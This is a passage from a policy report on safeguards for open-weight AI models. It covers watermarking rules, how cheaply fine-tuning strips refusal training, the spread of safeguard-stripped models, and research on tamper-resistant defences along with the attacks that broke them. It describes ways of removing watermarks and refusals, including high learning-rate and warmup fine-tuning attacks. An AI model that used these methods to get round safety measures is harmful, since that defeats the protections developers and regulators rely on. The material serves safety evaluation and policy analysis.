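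Microsoft released VibeVoice in 2025 with an inaudible watermark and a spoken disclaimer in each recording. The disclaimer tells anyone who hears the original recording that AI generated it, without the need for a detector. But anyone can cut it out with ordinary editing software. People who misused VibeVoice before Microsoft disabled its code repository had an obvious reason to remove the disclaimer, and neither protection let Microsoft stop them.

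Commitment 5 doesn't cover text, but developers have similar trouble watermarking it. Most text watermarks slightly change how the software chooses each word, so they don't work when users run their own software, as *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) explains. Researchers have therefore tried to put the watermark in the weights.

*Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested whether such watermarks survive common changes to open models: compression, removal of some weights, merging with other models and fine-tuning. Existing methods did not hold up well. Later that year, *MarkTune* (2025) reported a watermark that was nearly as detectable as those on hosted models and withstood several attempts to remove it. The 2026 work on merging introduced the first watermark designed to survive repeated merging with other models. These methods could keep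 watermarks in more of the ordinary derivatives of open models. Determined attempts at removal are harder to withstand, and the image results are a reason not to promise that a watermark will survive them.

### How many generators mark their pictures

Rijsbosch and colleagues checked 50 widely used image generators in early 2025. They made at least two pictures with each, one from a neutral prompt and one from a prompt for an obvious deepfake. They then examined the files with detection tools and read each service's documentation and, where available, its code.

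Nineteen of the 50 image generators studied (38%) used machine-readable marks. Twelve used metadata and eight used invisible watermarks; Google's Gemini used both. Nine (18%) put a visible label on the picture, but five of those let users remove it, sometimes by paying. The other four (8%) always applied one.

| Type of generator | Number checked | Machine-readable mark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
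| Company's own model in its own product | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| App using another company's model through an interface | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Open model or app on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| App under its own brand, underlying model not disclosed | 15 | 3 | 4 |

Whether pictures from Stability AI's models carry a watermark can depend on who runs the model. The company's own service, DreamStudio, put an invisible watermark in its pictures. Rijsbosch and colleagues also used Hugging Face's built-in demonstration tool to test five popular open models, including three versions of Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' FLUX.1-dev, and detected no watermark in any of the pictures.

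Pictures from six apps contained the invisible watermark from the free software library that Stability AI and Black Forest Labs use, although the apps' providers hadn't disclosed it. Five of the apps watermarked only some of their pictures. The researchers couldn't find the watermark in many other apps built on the two companies' models, so a default in the accompanying code reaches only some apps.

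The survey covers popular services, not a random sample, and doesn't estimate what share of AI-generated pictures carry a mark. The researchers may also have missed watermarks that companies don't disclose or that only the company can detect. The survey is still a useful check on the high marking scores in Wang and colleagues' study. That study gave credit for having a marking system, while Rijsbosch and colleagues looked at pictures, including those from apps that smaller companies had built on the large developers' models.

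### European rules for systems and models

The European Union's AI Act now requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a machine-readable way, so that people can detect them as artificial. Under Article 50(2), the marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

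The duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had a grace period that ended on 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The deadline was part of a wider set of amendments to the Act, which the EU published on 24 July as Regulation 2026/1744, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

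Rijsbosch and colleagues note that open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50. But the article applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them. A model becomes a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A developer that publishes only an image generator's weights therefore probably has no duty under Article 50 to mark the pictures. If it also runs a website where people can use the model, it has to mark the pictures made there. A company that downloads the weights and builds an app for European customers has the same duty for its app.

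In some ways this arrangement is sensible, because it makes the company that controls the software responsible for marking. According to William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published*, the Commission's guidelines also let the app's provider use a mark that the model's developer has built in, but the provider remains responsible for showing that it complies.

The arrangement is weakest where the person running the model wants to deceive. Someone who makes pictures on a home computer isn't offering a system to anyone. Article 50(4) separately requires users of AI systems to disclose deepfakes, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes an exception for personal, non-professional use. A fraudster wouldn't qualify for the exception, but is unlikely to obey the rule. The rules may be hard to enforce even against ordinary app companies, since only three of the 40 generators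 that Rijsbosch and colleagues found through web and app-store searches had a provider based in an EU country.

The Commission also has a voluntary code on how to comply. Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2025) reports that the first draft suggested that developers of open-weight models build marks into the weights during training to help downstream companies. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) reports that the final version, published on 10 June 2026, only encourages companies that supply a model on its own to put marks in the weights.

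Signatories to the code agree to make their marks non-removable "to the best of their abilities", according to the summary in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). They also agree to offer a way to detect marked content and to test their methods before putting a system on the market. The law firm Freshfields adds that they must securely sign and timestamp metadata, and watermark free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). An open-weight developer can make its best effort, but it should disclose if a mark can be removed in 14 minutes.

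By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026). Black Forest Labs, Meta, Mistral AI and Microsoft are among those that signed the section for providers. Stability AI was not on the Commission's list. Companies that haven't signed can still comply with the law in other ways, but they have to show the authorities that their methods are adequate. Signatories can rely on the code, which the Commission and the EU's AI Board have accepted as adequate.

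### California's duty to revoke licences

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, goes further in regulating what happens after a company hands over its generator. It covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in California. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems produce, and offer users a visible one. The hidden disclosure identifies the company, the system and its version, and the time the content was made. It must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. Companies must also provide a free detection tool.

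The legislature passed the act in 2024. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the act's start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, the day the European duty began.

If a company licenses its system, the contract must require the licensee to keep the system's ability to include the disclosure. If the company learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system.

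An open-weight developer can meet the act's literal requirement if its licence allows revocation, which Apache 2.0 doesn't. But the duty to revoke applies only when the developer knows that someone has removed the watermark, which it will rarely know about private copies, and revoking the licence doesn't restore the watermark. The user threshold is also hard to apply to open models, because a developer can't count the people who use private copies.

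A different part of AB 853 may have more effect. From 1 January 2027, it prohibits websites that offer generative AI systems for download from knowingly providing systems that lack the required disclosures. This would affect sites such as Hugging Face. But a site may not know that someone has removed the watermark from a derivative unless the uploader says so or somebody tests it. The original developer could help by giving the site access to its detector, so that the site could generate a few pictures with each derivative and check them.

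### What an open-weight developer can promise

A developer can promise that its published model will watermark every picture or recording it generates unless someone modifies the model. To keep that promise, the developer should put the watermark in the weights, not only in the accompanying code. With Stable Signature, this takes about a minute of training once the extractor exists, so even a small company could do it.

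Watermarking by default would be useful even though a watermark can be removed quickly. The companies behind most of the unmarked apps that Rijsbosch and colleagues found had probably never added a watermark, rather than tried to defeat one. If popular open models came with watermarks in their weights, as the researchers recommend, these companies would have to do extra work to remove them, and honest users would mark their pictures automatically.

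The developer can also promise a public detector, but needs to explain what its results mean. If the detector finds the mark at a one-in-a-billion false-alarm rate, the picture almost certainly came from the model, unless someone has forged the mark. If it finds nothing, the picture could be a photograph or the output of another generator or of a copy of the model without the watermark.

Suppose people make 1,000 fake news pictures with an open model, 900 with the published version and 100 with a copy altered so that it no longer adds watermarks. A detector that finds 99% of intact watermarks would catch 891 pictures, or about 89%. But it would miss all 100 pictures whose makers deliberately avoided detection, and those are likely to include the most harmful ones. A developer that advertised the 89% figure without explaining this would mislead the public.

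Stability AI can't promise that everything people make with its model will carry a mark, although commitment 5 seems to call for this by covering content from "any of their publicly available systems". A developer could argue that its "system" is its own website and that a downloaded copy is somebody else's system, much as the AI Act separates systems from models. On that reading, Stability AI could meet the commitment by marking the output of its hosted service. But the commitment is meant to help people recognise AI-generated content, and people also see pictures made with downloaded copies.

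A more honest pledge would separately cover the hosted service, the default in the published weights and the detector. Before release, the developer could have outside researchers try to strip the watermark and publish how long it took, but not the method. Regulators and platforms would then know whether the watermark took 14 minutes or six days to remove.

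## What refusal training is worth after release

A language model's refusals are part of its weights, so everyone who downloads the model gets them. In Seoul III, companies promise to explain how they will keep risk below their thresholds, and the text gives "modifying system behaviours" as one example. A developer that trains its model to refuse harmful requests can truthfully list this training as a mitigation. How much credit the mitigation deserves depends on whether the refusals survive what people do to the model.

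### How a model learns to refuse

After its main training run, a model continues whatever text it receives and does not reliably refuse requests. Developers usually train it to refuse in two steps. In instruction tuning, they train the model on sample requests paired with good answers, which for harmful requests are refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Both steps mainly change how the model responds, so a model that refuses to explain how to make a poison may still contain the explanation.

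Filters and access controls need a host. Besides these, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) lists two kinds of safeguard, limiting what a model knows and training it to behave well. Developers of the strongest open-weight models usually rely on training the model to refuse. Tse and colleagues call safety training "the only mitigation that continues to apply" after release.

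### What further training does to refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) how little fine-tuning it takes to undo refusal training. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI hosts, and Meta's open Llama-2-7b-Chat on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 1.8% to between 87% and 92% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3% to between 50% and 80% for Llama. Developers had used thousands or millions of examples to make such models safe.

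The run with ten examples cost less than $0.20 through OpenAI's service. Removing safety training from larger models costs more, but still little. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites a team that did it to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200 in computing. For GLM-5.3, Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost at about $1,200. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that GLM-5.3 complied with every harmful request in one set of tests once its safeguards were removed, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

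People can also weaken refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the same two models on popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of answers with the worst score rose from about 5% to between 24% and 32% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from under 1% to between 12% and 19% for Llama.

Newer models have the same weakness. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, each trained on about 1,600 harmless examples. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model answered rose by at least 10 percentage points. The type of data made a large difference, as the results for five of the models show. The ranges cover several training runs on each type of data.

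| Model | Harmful requests answered by the original | After general or coding instructions | After maths or medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |

These versions came from fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added parameters. When the team retrained all of Llama-3.1-8B's weights on instruction data, the model answered between 53.5% and 84.4% of the harmful requests.

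A company can't safely assume that training on its own data will leave a model's refusals intact. Training on maths problems had little or no effect on most of the models, but it raised harmful answers by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Even runs with the same model and data but different random settings differed by up to 26 points. The company has to test the finished model to know whether it still refuses harmful requests.

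Many people use models that have been through this kind of training. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of Hugging Face, found that models made by supervised fine-tuning, which trains on sample answers, accounted for 21% of downloads. Their makers can preserve refusals to some extent by mixing in examples of them, though someone who wants the refusals gone will leave those examples out. When Qi and colleagues added such examples to one of the ordinary datasets, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst score fell from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above the original 5.5%.

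Cao and colleagues also tested whether the weakened models still recognised harmful requests. They trained a simple classifier on the original model's internal calculations to separate harmful from harmless requests, then applied it unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, it still separated the two almost perfectly in every version. Just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. Since the information that a request was harmful was still in the model, this suggests that ordinary fine-tuning damages the connection between recognising harm and refusing. However, the classifier shows only what information is present and can't prove that the model uses it.

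### The safety gap

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, estimate dangerous capability by multiplying two numbers: *a*, the share of questions about hazardous subjects that the model answers correctly, and *c*, the share of dangerous requests it complies with. If the subscript 0 stands for the original model and 1 for the stripped one, then

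safety gap = *a*₁*c*₁ − *a*₀*c*₀

To measure *a*, the team used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Models rarely refuse these questions because they are mostly harmless in themselves. To measure *c*, the team wrote 1,111 dangerous requests with the help of a language model. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

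Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the versions stripped of their safeguards complied with up to 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, so the safeguards had suppressed the answers without removing the knowledge. Accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size, from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest.

The gap therefore grows with model size. If the smallest and largest Llama models both complied with 5% of requests before the change and 95% after it, the gap would be 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the smallest and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the largest. The original models would score only 0.03 and 0.04, so a developer that tested them with their refusals intact would see almost no increase in danger from the smallest to the largest.

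Removing safeguards by fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 points, although the drop was smaller for larger models. A second method caused no noticeable loss, so removing safeguards doesn't necessarily leave an attacker with a worse model.

The absolute numbers warrant some caution. Guessing on four-option questions gets 25% of them right, so even an ignorant model would have a sizeable gap if it complied with everything. Multiplying the two numbers also assumes that a model is as accurate on dangerous requests as on harmless questions about the same subjects, which may overstate the danger. The team studied only two families of models, but the trend has a simple explanation that probably applies more widely. A larger model knows more, so there is more for its refusals to hold back.

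Tse and colleagues recommend that developers estimate the gap before training, when they decide how large a model to build. Developers can later use a worst-case fine-tuning test to measure what the model can do once its refusal training has been removed.

Much may depend on refusals in a current model like GLM-5.3, because they are the only barrier to using its ability to build exploits in a downloaded copy. In Anthropic's tests, as Vonk reports them, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release, did so in 56 of 410.

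### Why one modified copy is enough

Few people have the skill and equipment to retrain a very large model, but, as Tse and colleagues note, others need neither if someone publishes the retrained model. Someone pays once to remove the refusal training, whether $200 or $1,200, and everyone who finds the copy can use it.

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed recent count of such copies. It covers Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026 and identifies 3,471 original models whose makers had deliberately removed safeguards. Other people had repackaged them into 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 per original. Compression lets people run the models on ordinary computers.

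At least 1,055 accounts published originals, and 61% of them published only one. Production rose from about 89 models a month to about 338 after the November 2025 release of a program that automated much of the work. Repackaging was far more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of the compressed copies. Removing an original does little once these accounts have copied it. One of the three later disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that its models persist in other people's copies.

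The study also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that used or recommended stripped models, including chatbots, document tools and cybersecurity programs. A language model classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. The researchers didn't check its accuracy against human judgement, so these figures are approximate. They also leave out private copies and other model-sharing sites.

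Other counts differ because they use other definitions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 stripped models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face, with an average of 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in total. A few popular models may account for much of that total. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 more than 6,500 models on the site had tags indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

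Stripped models don't answer every unsafe request. 10a Labs cites an earlier study in which they complied with 74.1%. Some users have legitimate reasons to want these models, such as security work that the original model would refuse. Hugging Face's policy bans models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but that ban doesn't cover general-purpose models without refusals. In early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but Stokel-Walker found others still available in November.

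Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that offering the result on a mass scale was a different matter. Nvidia, which signed both the White House and Seoul commitments, is buying Hugging Face. It will then be able to take down stripped versions of other developers' models, though neither commitment requires it to.

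### What refusals still prevent

Most people use a model without modifying it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and identifies highly motivated attackers as the main concern. Refusals can stop a teenager who asks for something dangerous on impulse, or keep a shop's chatbot from giving a customer harmful instructions.

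Refusal training often works well against plain requests. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 gave harmful responses in 0.33% of tests without an attack and 9.6% of those with jailbreak prompts. Kimi K2.5's rate rose from 0.33% to 0.73%. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a model related to DeepSeek-V3.2, gave harmful responses in 11.67% of the plain tests and 45.33% of those with jailbreaks. Developers evidently differ in how much refusal training they do or how well they do it, and a pledge to "train the model to refuse" doesn't reflect those differences.

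Refusals can also be missing from the start. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found in July 2026 that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, much as Kimi K3's did. Refusal training is hard in cybersecurity because attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai designed GLM-5.3's protections to distinguish malicious tasks from bug fixing, teaching and authorised testing. A host can check whether a customer is an authorised tester, but a downloaded model can rely only on what the user tells it.

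People get round the refusals of hosted models too, so those refusals don't deserve full credit either. Qi and colleagues removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, and OpenAI's screening flagged none of the 100 harmful examples they used. But the altered model stayed on OpenAI's servers, and the team told OpenAI about the problem before publishing, so the company could change its screening or withdraw the model.

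The harm so far may be smaller than the counts of stripped models suggest. Lambert observed on 6 October 2026 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights, according to Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026). This is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but it is limited because a month is short and investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker ran in private.

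Under Seoul III, an open-weight developer can count refusal training as a mitigation for accidents and casual misuse. It should count for almost nothing against severe risks such as biological weapons or major cyberattacks, because the people who pose those risks are determined enough to remove a model's refusals or look for a copy without them. Unless the developer has strong evidence that its safeguards survive retraining, it should compare the model with its thresholds as if the refusals were absent, in line with Tse and colleagues' advice to judge a release by its most dangerous modified version.

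## Whether tamper-resistant safeguards could make open releases compliant

Refusal training offers little protection against severe misuse because people can remove it cheaply. A safeguard that survived retraining would offer more, since it would stay in the weights and keep working on computers the developer can't control. Researchers have built several safeguards meant to do this. The best withstand far more retraining than refusal training does, but nobody has yet shown that one can stop a determined attacker.

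### What tamper resistance means

A definition has to cover what the attacker may do, how much harmful ability may return, and how useful the model must remain. Let *B* be a budget, which limits the attacker's data, computation and skill and lists the kinds of modification that count. An attack *a* turns the released weights θ into *a*(θ). If *H* measures harmful capability and *U* measures ordinary performance, a safeguard is tamper-resistant within *B* when

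*H*(*a*(θ)) ≤ *h* for every attack *a* within *B*, and *U*(θ) ≥ *u*

Here *h* is the highest level of harmful capability the developer will accept, and *u* is the lowest level of ordinary performance it will accept. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer could defeat attacks by overwriting the weights with random noise, but the model would then be useless. The second condition is necessary to rule this out.

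A claim that a safeguard resists tampering must specify the attacker's resources. Any model that refuses harmful requests would pass if attackers couldn't alter it, but no model would pass if their resources were unlimited, because a group with enough data and computing power could train a dangerous model from scratch. Tamirisa and colleagues therefore assume an attacker with limited computing power, who might fine-tune the model for 500 steps, each of which processes a batch of examples and adjusts the weights once.

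Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, compare claims that safeguards are durable to the ratings given to safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes, but the rating doesn't cover longer attacks.

*TamperBench* shows how much a defence's success depends on the strength of the attack. Researchers applied a defence called Booster to the small model Qwen3-8B and tuned its settings. They then fine-tuned the model for at most 64 steps on data that was 2% harmful. Booster cut the resulting harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1. Under a full-strength attack, the defended model scored at least 0.82. A developer who truthfully called the model tamper-resistant after the first test would have to withdraw the claim after the second.

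The kinds of modification in the budget matter too. Most research has focused on harmful fine-tuning. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* criticises this as an incomplete test, because people who run a model themselves can also manipulate its prompts or internal calculations with far fewer resources.

The budget should also reflect the best-equipped group likely to share its results. If a group spends $200,000 removing a safeguard and 1,000 people use its copy, the cost is $200 per person.

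### Training a model against simulated attacks

Tamirisa and colleagues developed Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which trains a model against attacks before release. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and made separate versions meant to lack expert knowledge relevant to biological, chemical or cyber weapons.

They first pushed the model's internal calculations on hazardous text towards random values. Fine-tuning can easily undo this kind of unlearning, so they then ran a loop 750 times:

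1. Copy the current model and attack the copy by fine-tuning it for 64 steps.
2. Give the attacked copy hazardous text and measure how well it can predict the next words.
3. Calculate how to change the original model's weights so that the same attack would recover less.
4. Calculate how to change them so that the model still performs well on harmless text.
5. Apply both changes to the original and discard the copy.

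In symbols, the loop looks for the weights θ that minimise

α · E[*R*(*a*(θ))] + β · *K*(θ)

*R* is low when the attacked copy's next-word predictions on hazardous text are very uncertain, and E averages *R* over the simulated attacks. *K* is the usual error in predicting harmless text plus a measure of how far the model's internal values on that text have moved since the loop began. α and β set the balance between the two aims, and for biology the team used 4 and 1.

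Calculating the third step exactly would take a great deal of computation, because each of the 64 adjustments depends on the ones before it. The team instead used an approximation that treats the whole attack as a fixed amount added to the original weights.

The choice of *R* made a large difference. When the team rewarded the model for increasing the attacker's errors, it learned to disrupt only the first few steps of an attack, and the attacker soon recovered. Rewarding uncertainty about the next word instead disrupted the attack through all 64 steps.

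The team then ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks on each version, most lasting 500 steps. The table compares TAR with RMU, an earlier unlearning method that also scrambles a model's calculations on hazardous text. It shows the share of multiple-choice questions each model answered correctly, where guessing would get 25%.

| Subject | Unprotected model | TAR before attack | TAR after attacks (average) | RMU after attacks (average) | General knowledge, unprotected → TAR |
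|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 64.9% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 46.0% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 42.2% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

TAR kept most of the hazardous knowledge suppressed but lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. Some attacks worked better than the averages suggest, and an attacker can choose those. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR was less reliable against fine-tuning that trains only a small number of parameters, which is also the cheapest kind.

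TAR did less to protect refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time on the TAR model and 72.5% on the model with ordinary refusal training.

### What happened when other researchers repeated the tests

Qi and colleagues re-examined TAR and representation noising, another method from 2024. Representation noising trains a model to make its internal calculations on harmful questions resemble random noise. Its developers reported that their model still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. They acknowledged that an attacker could break the defence with a high learning rate, which makes each adjustment to the weights larger.

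Qi and colleagues tested only the kinds of attack that each team claimed to resist. Starting from the original code and the released models, they ran each attack five times, changing only the random settings, such as the order of the training examples. At two of the learning rates they tested, the worst result for representation noising was almost as harmful as the result for the unprotected model.

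A later study repeated three attacks on TAR's biology version. The original TAR paper had reported that two of them failed completely and the third partly succeeded. When repeated, each attack raised the model's score above 60% in the best of five runs, close to the unprotected model's score.

Repetition matters because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose an attack works one time in five. A developer who tries it once has an 80% chance of seeing it fail, while an attacker who tries it five times has a 67% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵).

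Qi and colleagues also worked out why some attacks on TAR failed. The first few steps of fine-tuning changed the model so much that they probably wrecked its performance. When the team raised the learning rate gradually over 100 steps instead of 30, and lowered it again later, the attack worked much more consistently. Fine-tuning on the text that TAR was supposed to preserve also recovered much of the hazardous knowledge.

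One version of the TAR model had never lost the knowledge. It scored about 25% on the biology questions in the standard format, but more than 45% when the team put the same questions in a chat format. TAR's developers fixed this in a second version, but that version often gave nonsensical answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8% on school-level maths problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model, and its programming score fell from 54.7% to 21.1%. The general-knowledge scores in the original paper didn't reflect most of this damage because they came from multiple-choice questions.

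According to Qi and colleagues, TAR's developers claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. A later version of the TAR paper claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

Broader testing in 2026 produced similar results. *TamperBench* tested 21 open models, five of which had published defences, against nine kinds of attack, and searched for the most effective settings for each attack. An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test. The best attack on each model still raised its harmfulness score above 0.74.

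The researchers also rebuilt seven defences and applied them to three models. None of the defences resisted the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. The published TAR model's worst harmfulness score was 0.12 lower than the unprotected model's, but it scored only about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with 45% for the unprotected model.

Casper and colleagues estimate that the best defences of this kind withstand several hundred steps of attack when outsiders test them, although developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples. They doubt that even thousands of steps would be much of a barrier, since an attack that long may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

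### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

The methods above try to suppress knowledge that a model has already learned. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, leaving less for fine-tuning to recover. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens of text.

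The researchers wanted to remove expert biology from the training data that might help someone build a weapon. They used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then searched the training data for documents containing at least two of the terms. Their stricter filter removed every match, about 8% of the documents in the main training run and 9% of those in a shorter final stage. A milder version used a small classifier to recheck the matches in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to about 5%. Filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

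The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous text, more than ten times as much as existing defences could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text didn't raise their hazardous knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that trains a model to scramble its own calculations on hazardous text.

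The filtered models showed no clear loss outside biology on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. But the models weren't competitive with other open models of their size, and the team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer about half of the hazardous biology questions. Filtering might have side effects in stronger models that didn't show up in these.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that their attacks used little text in absolute terms. The amount was about 0.06% of the text used to train the models. Each attack took around 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, or about $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 per processor per hour.

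Good training data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The hazardous biology documents came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and those documents were fairly harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. An attacker would need experts to collect the dangerous material itself. Nobody has measured how the effort of building such a dataset relates to the damage it can do, so it is unknown how much the need for data would slow an attacker down.

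A more basic weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if the user puts it in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models performed well when given the relevant summary with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

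O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could also read it without a model's help. This is a fair point about a single fact in a summary, but it is less reassuring for a long project of finding and combining many papers, where a model could save a novice a lot of work. Casper and colleagues expect a model with no background in a subject to search and interpret the literature less well than one trained in it, as is true of people, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

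Filtering doesn't always work, and Casper and colleagues cite OpenAI's gpt-oss as an example. They can't fully explain why its results differed from those in *Deep Ignorance*, because developers rarely publish how much data they removed. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biology to the training data, but this often increased the models' scores on hazardous questions.

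### Putting dangerous knowledge in a part that can be withheld

A filter can miss hazardous documents and remove useful ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* could catch 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. The rest were useful material that would be excluded from training.

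Shilov and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, train a model on all the data but confine what it learns about one subject to a small reserved part of the network. The training software adjusts only the reserved part when it processes a document on that subject, and switches that part off when the document is clearly about something else. Documents that may or may not be on the subject can change the whole network. After training, the developer sets the weights in the reserved part to zero.

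This method tolerates labelling errors better than filtering does. Once the reserved part of the model starts to specialise in the subject, unlabelled documents about that subject mostly change that part too, so removing the part also removes much of what the model learned from them.

The team trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed the model's knowledge of biology. They then measured how much biology text it needed to relearn the subject to the level of an ordinary model.

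| Method | Biology text needed to relearn the subject |
|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million tokens |
| Reserved part, removed after training | 92 million tokens |

Reserving part of the model thus protected against relearning as well as the strictest filter did, and the model kept more of its other knowledge for the same amount of forgetting. Training took about 6% more computation to reach the same general performance. The main doubt is whether these results would hold for today's largest open models, which have thousands of times as many parameters. In separate tests on even smaller models, less knowledge leaked out of the reserved part as the models grew, but the largest model in those tests had only 64 million parameters.

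This method and filtering both require training a model from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes REX, a method for existing mixture-of-experts models. In these models, a component called a router sends each piece of text to a few of many smaller networks, called experts.

REX finds the experts that a model uses more for hazardous text than for ordinary text, and adds copies of them. Further training on hazardous text then changes only the new experts, while training on ordinary text changes only the old ones. Meanwhile, the router learns to send hazardous text to the new experts. The developer can then cut them out and use a light version of RMU to clean up what remains. The developer releases the reduced model to the public and keeps the full one for authorised users.

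Jin and colleagues applied REX to three open models. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, removing the new experts lowered the score on hazardous biology questions by 48.4 points, while the general knowledge score changed by less than three points. After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning, the reduced model's hazardous biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%. With RMU alone, it rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model's 83.2%.

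These results are promising, but they don't show that REX would survive an attack. The fine-tuning was ordinary further training, with no attempt to recover the hazardous knowledge. REX also reattaches the new experts during this training so that they can absorb any hazardous knowledge that returns, then removes them again. Someone who downloads the reduced model doesn't have those experts, so whatever they teach the model stays in the remaining parts.

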